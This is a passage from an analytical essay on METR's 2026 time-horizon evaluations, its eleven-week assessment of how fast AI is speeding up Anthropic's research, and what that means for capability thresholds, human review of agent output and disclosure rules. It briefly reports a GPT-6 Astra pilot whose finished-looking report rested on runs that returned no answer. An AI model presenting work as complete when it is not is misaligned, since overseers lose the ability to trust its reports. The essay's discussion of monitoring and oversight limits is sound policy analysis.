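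Public evidence from inside Anthropic includes informal reports from staff that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. Cotra calculates that doubling the company's overall progress would take a speed-up of around ten times, because progress also depends on computing power and new ideas get harder to find. The two numbers are close, but Cotra considers the calculation very uncertain. The staff were also estimating their own productivity, which developers in the 2025 trial got wrong, although people who misjudge a 19% slowdown could still be right that a twelvefold speed-up is large.

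Naam's claim about growth is weaker than the claim about the size of the gap. The 80% horizon seems to have grown slowly, but a steady share of impossible or badly described tasks would hold it down even if agents were improving fast. OpenAI's figures imply a doubling time of about five months for the 50% horizon, barely outside METR's interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. That difference is too small to refute METR's trend, given that there are only two months of data and researchers were changing what they delegated.

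OpenAI's figures refute a common reading of the trend, that a model with a 40-hour horizon can take over half of the week-long tasks in a real research team. Kinniment and colleagues found shorter horizons on tasks with expensive feedback, which brings the benchmark closer to OpenAI's results, as one would expect if expensive experiments are part of what makes real research hard. But agents did only somewhat worse on those tasks, so expensive feedback alone can't explain the whole gap. To narrow down the other causes, OpenAI could draw a random sample of delegated tasks, remove the impossible ones, and pay newcomers to do the rest while METR's staff time them.

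## What the results mean for oversight

A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer has promised to take further steps, such as adding safeguards before training a model further or releasing it. METR's 2026 evaluations are most relevant to the threshold for automated AI research in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. That threshold is met if progress doubles from its earlier pace and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra explains that it is also met if Anthropic only expects such a doubling. Early in November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

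The threshold concerns the company's pace of research, so a test score alone cannot show that Anthropic has crossed it. When it releases a model, Anthropic argues from the model's abilities instead. It rated the risk from automated research low for Claude Fable 5.1 because the model remained well below its human researchers and its effect on the pace of research was in line with current trends. Anthropic cited METR's tests as consistent with this. But when METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 later in September, it wrote that it was not trying to verify compliance with any specific threshold.

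Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic's decisions about whether a new model crosses a threshold come down to "vibes". The company gathers a lot of data, the model scores somewhat higher than the last one, and the company then decides whether that is enough. Mowshowitz thinks most of these decisions have been good, but an outsider can't check a decision without knowing which result would have reversed it.

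### Showing that a model can't do something

One success without cheating shows that a model can do a task. A failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the cause may be a poor scaffold, a small budget or bad luck. Suppose a model fails all 38 tasks in a test, and each task is an independent trial with the same chance of success. That chance could still be as high as 7.6%, since a model with a 7.6% success rate would fail all 38 about one time in twenty. A developer that ran 1,000 copies on similar tasks might then get about 76 successes.

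In June, METR could not establish an upper bound for Claude Mythos 5 using its 38 hard tasks, some of which the model solved. METR concluded that it would need to develop more hard tasks to establish that bound by testing alone.

Time horizons have the same problem. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the 50% horizon of an early Claude Mythos Preview as at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The 55-hour figure is not a reliable upper bound, because the longest task in the suite takes 30 hours. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* had already given a much higher tentative estimate of between a month and several years for public models on 1 March. That estimate applies to software tasks that are easy to check, and assumes spending as much on the AI as a person would cost. The horizon at 90% reliability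 would be much shorter.

METR's later evaluations relied heavily on information from Anthropic. For both Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, METR supplemented its own tests with a questionnaire for the company and an interview with an employee. METR thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research, but it was not certain.

METR couldn't determine from tests of Opus 5.5 whether AI had already accelerated Anthropic's research during the model's development, because that depends on how Anthropic's staff used earlier models.

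When tests give no upper bound on a model's horizon, the fact that the model is on trend becomes an important part of the safety argument. This is reasonable evidence that a new model is not a sudden leap, but much weaker evidence that it is safe, because at a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon of on-trend models grows tenfold within a year.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, looked at the company's whole research effort. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, according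 to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published evidence centres on AECI, the company's benchmark index.

| Estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
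| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration may not be real, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered in late 2025.

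METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. The pace of progress could still double, because AI can speed up researchers without replacing them. Cotra's estimate that this would require researchers to work ten times as fast comes from a simple model. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding them takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing stays fixed, the required speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Cotra's figure is higher because it also allows for the remaining ideas being harder to find. On this model, an overseer who waits for the overall pace to double will act long after AI has transformed researchers'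 daily work.

Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold is disputed. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, thinks it has. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic did not apply the threshold to Mythos 5.2, which it released days after METR's report. Anthropic could reply that the main estimate, 1.9, is below 2, and that METR measured well-specified tasks while the policy concerns capabilities overall. If only AI's share of the acceleration counts, the estimate falls to about 1.7 (1 plus 80% of 0.9). But the policy also covers acceleration that Anthropic expects, and it requires only that AI be a plausible cause, so Cotra's reading seems more natural.

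Anthropic's estimates had been close to the threshold for months. Its August Risk Report stated that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in that assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. The private version of the report was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the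 early warning threshold.

Readers can't check the main conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. According to METR, Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster, which is a reasonable concern when the subject is how to speed up AI research. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It also acknowledged that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. The redacted material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which matters because METR saw nothing that would clearly prevent further acceleration.

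The access to internal models still mattered because, as Mowshowitz points out, their results rule out a single jump at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged pace. Someone who looked only at public models could argue for that interpretation. The size of the acceleration surprised METR's team. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### If a rule takes a year to adopt

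Suppose a government starts work in December 2026 on a rule for AI that can do a month-long software project (about 170 hours of skilled work), and adopting the rule takes 12 months. On METR's trend line, the best 50% horizon is about 50 hours this month. The table uses METR's estimate of the doubling time and both ends of the estimate's interval.

The last two columns assume that AI's horizon on real work is a fixed fraction of its benchmark horizon. The 18-fold gap is between METR's horizon for GPT-6 Astra and the rough horizon implied by OpenAI's internal success rates. The gap shrinks to about sixfold after guessed corrections for impossible tasks and newcomers' slower work.

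| Doubling time | Benchmark horizon after 12 months | Benchmark reaches 170 hours | Real work reaches 170 hours, 6-fold gap | Real work reaches 170 hours, 18-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months | 2,600 hours | 4 months | 9 months | 12.5 months |
| 3.6 months | 500 hours | 6 months | 16 months | 21 months |
| 4.9 months | 270 hours | 9 months | 21 months | 29 months |

If the benchmark is a good guide to real work, the rule comes too late at every doubling time. If there is an 18-fold gap between the benchmark and real work, the rule comes in time at every doubling time, though by only two weeks at the fastest. The size of this gap therefore matters as much to the rule's timing as the doubling time does. If AI is also improving more slowly at real work than on the benchmark, as Naam argues, the government has even more time.

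By the same arithmetic, a government that needs *L* months to act should begin when the horizon reaches the level it is worried about divided by 2^(*L*/*D*), where *D* is the doubling time in months. If it needs 12 months and wants a rule in place before benchmark horizons reach 1,000 hours, it would have to start at 180 hours if the doubling time is 4.9 months and at 100 hours if it is 3.6 months. If the doubling time is 2.1 months, it would have to start at 19 hours, which the trend line passed last summer.

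### More work than people can check

Someone has to check what agents produce, and longer tasks leave more to check. Suppose reviewing a task takes a tenth of the time an expert would need to complete it. A two-hour task then needs 12 minutes of review, and a 40-hour task needs four hours. If three agents each finish a 40-hour task in a day, their reviewer has 12 hours of work to do before the next day's output arrives.

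*When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, mostly by directing and reviewing Claude. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But the volume is a problem for reviewers whether or not all of the code is useful. If engineers once spent 10% of their time reading one another's code, reading eight times as much at the same speed would take 80%.

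Checking only a sample saves time but can miss rare errors. If 10 of 1,000 changes contain a serious error and a reviewer studies 50 chosen at random, there is about a 60% chance that the sample includes none of the 10.

Automatic checking removes most of the work of human review when someone can specify success exactly. With Lean, for example, people did not have to read the Riemann proof. In GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment for Epoch, however, the code ran and the report looked complete, but a key finding came from runs that had returned no answer. A program could have flagged the empty answers only if someone had thought of that failure beforehand. A second AI could read the report, but it may miss the same errors as the first.

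METR studied four companies' internal models and found that agents could complete projects that take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but were significantly weaker when a task needed strategic judgement. Human review is therefore most necessary on tasks that need such judgement.

### What the possible responses cost

Evaluators could write harder tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars. METR's trend line has already passed 32 hours. For 200-hour tasks, the same plan would take 20,000 hours, or $4 million to $7 million at the $200 to $350 an hour that METR now pays. METR could afford this, since its *Updates* page lists about $71 million in funding commitments raised in the six months to August. Time is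 a tighter limit than money, because if a new suite takes six months to build, horizons will have roughly tripled by the time it is ready. Harder software tasks would also still mainly measure work that a program can score.

Companies could share more data about how they use AI internally. This data is easy to collect and comes from real work, but the companies choose what to measure. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied partly on a staff survey about model use. In a review that May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people answer such questions poorly. METR also objected that the argument did not account for how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

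Evaluators who work inside a company can question the staff and look at data that nobody prepared for publication. The assessment of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. Two such assessments a year at each of five developers would occupy about six people full time, which is little work compared with building a 200-hour test suite. METR argues that regular assessments of a whole company are more promising than tests of one model at release, partly because companies use models internally before they release them.

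METR's assessments depend on the company's cooperation. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. METR takes no payment, but it accepts access and free tokens, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic could edit METR's summaries of its model evaluations before METR signed off on them. METR disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

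Disclosure rules would reduce this dependence. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers work with METR to produce and publish evidence on internal incidents, on whether internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught, and on how much AI is speeding up capability growth. A law could require this evidence from every developer, along with a central estimate and a range. Readers of Anthropic's August report would have learned much more from these than from "not yet by a factor of 2". Detailed figures may help competitors, but a government could avoid most of that by reading them in confidence. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Officials would need enough expertise to interpret what they received, and companies still couldn't disclose what they hadn't measured.

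### How much to act on the trend

Cotra calls METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Mowshowitz thinks fully self-improving AI could be less than a year away and that the companies could still choose to stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry in September to slow down. Their case doesn't require a precise forecast, because even at the longest doubling time in METR's interval, a government that waits for conclusive evidence may have too little time left to act on it.

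Others think the trend is too weak a guide for large decisions. Transformer notes that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, called METR's time horizon the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, but it may still be a poor one. The acceleration that Epoch AI found was mainly in programming and mathematics. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop in July 2025 where experts disagreed about how likely AI was to automate AI research. Some observers regard the use of AI in AI research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which describes the workshop, nevertheless concluded that automated AI research could be a source of major strategic surprise.

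The sceptics' evidence is strongest against using the trend to predict when AI will be able to run a research team. It is much weaker against outside access and disclosure, which would impose little burden if progress slows and would show whether it has. A halt to training would be a far greater burden, so its supporters need evidence that acceleration extends to real research and is likely to continue. A second assessment of Anthropic in 2027 could provide some of that evidence by showing whether the rate had risen again.
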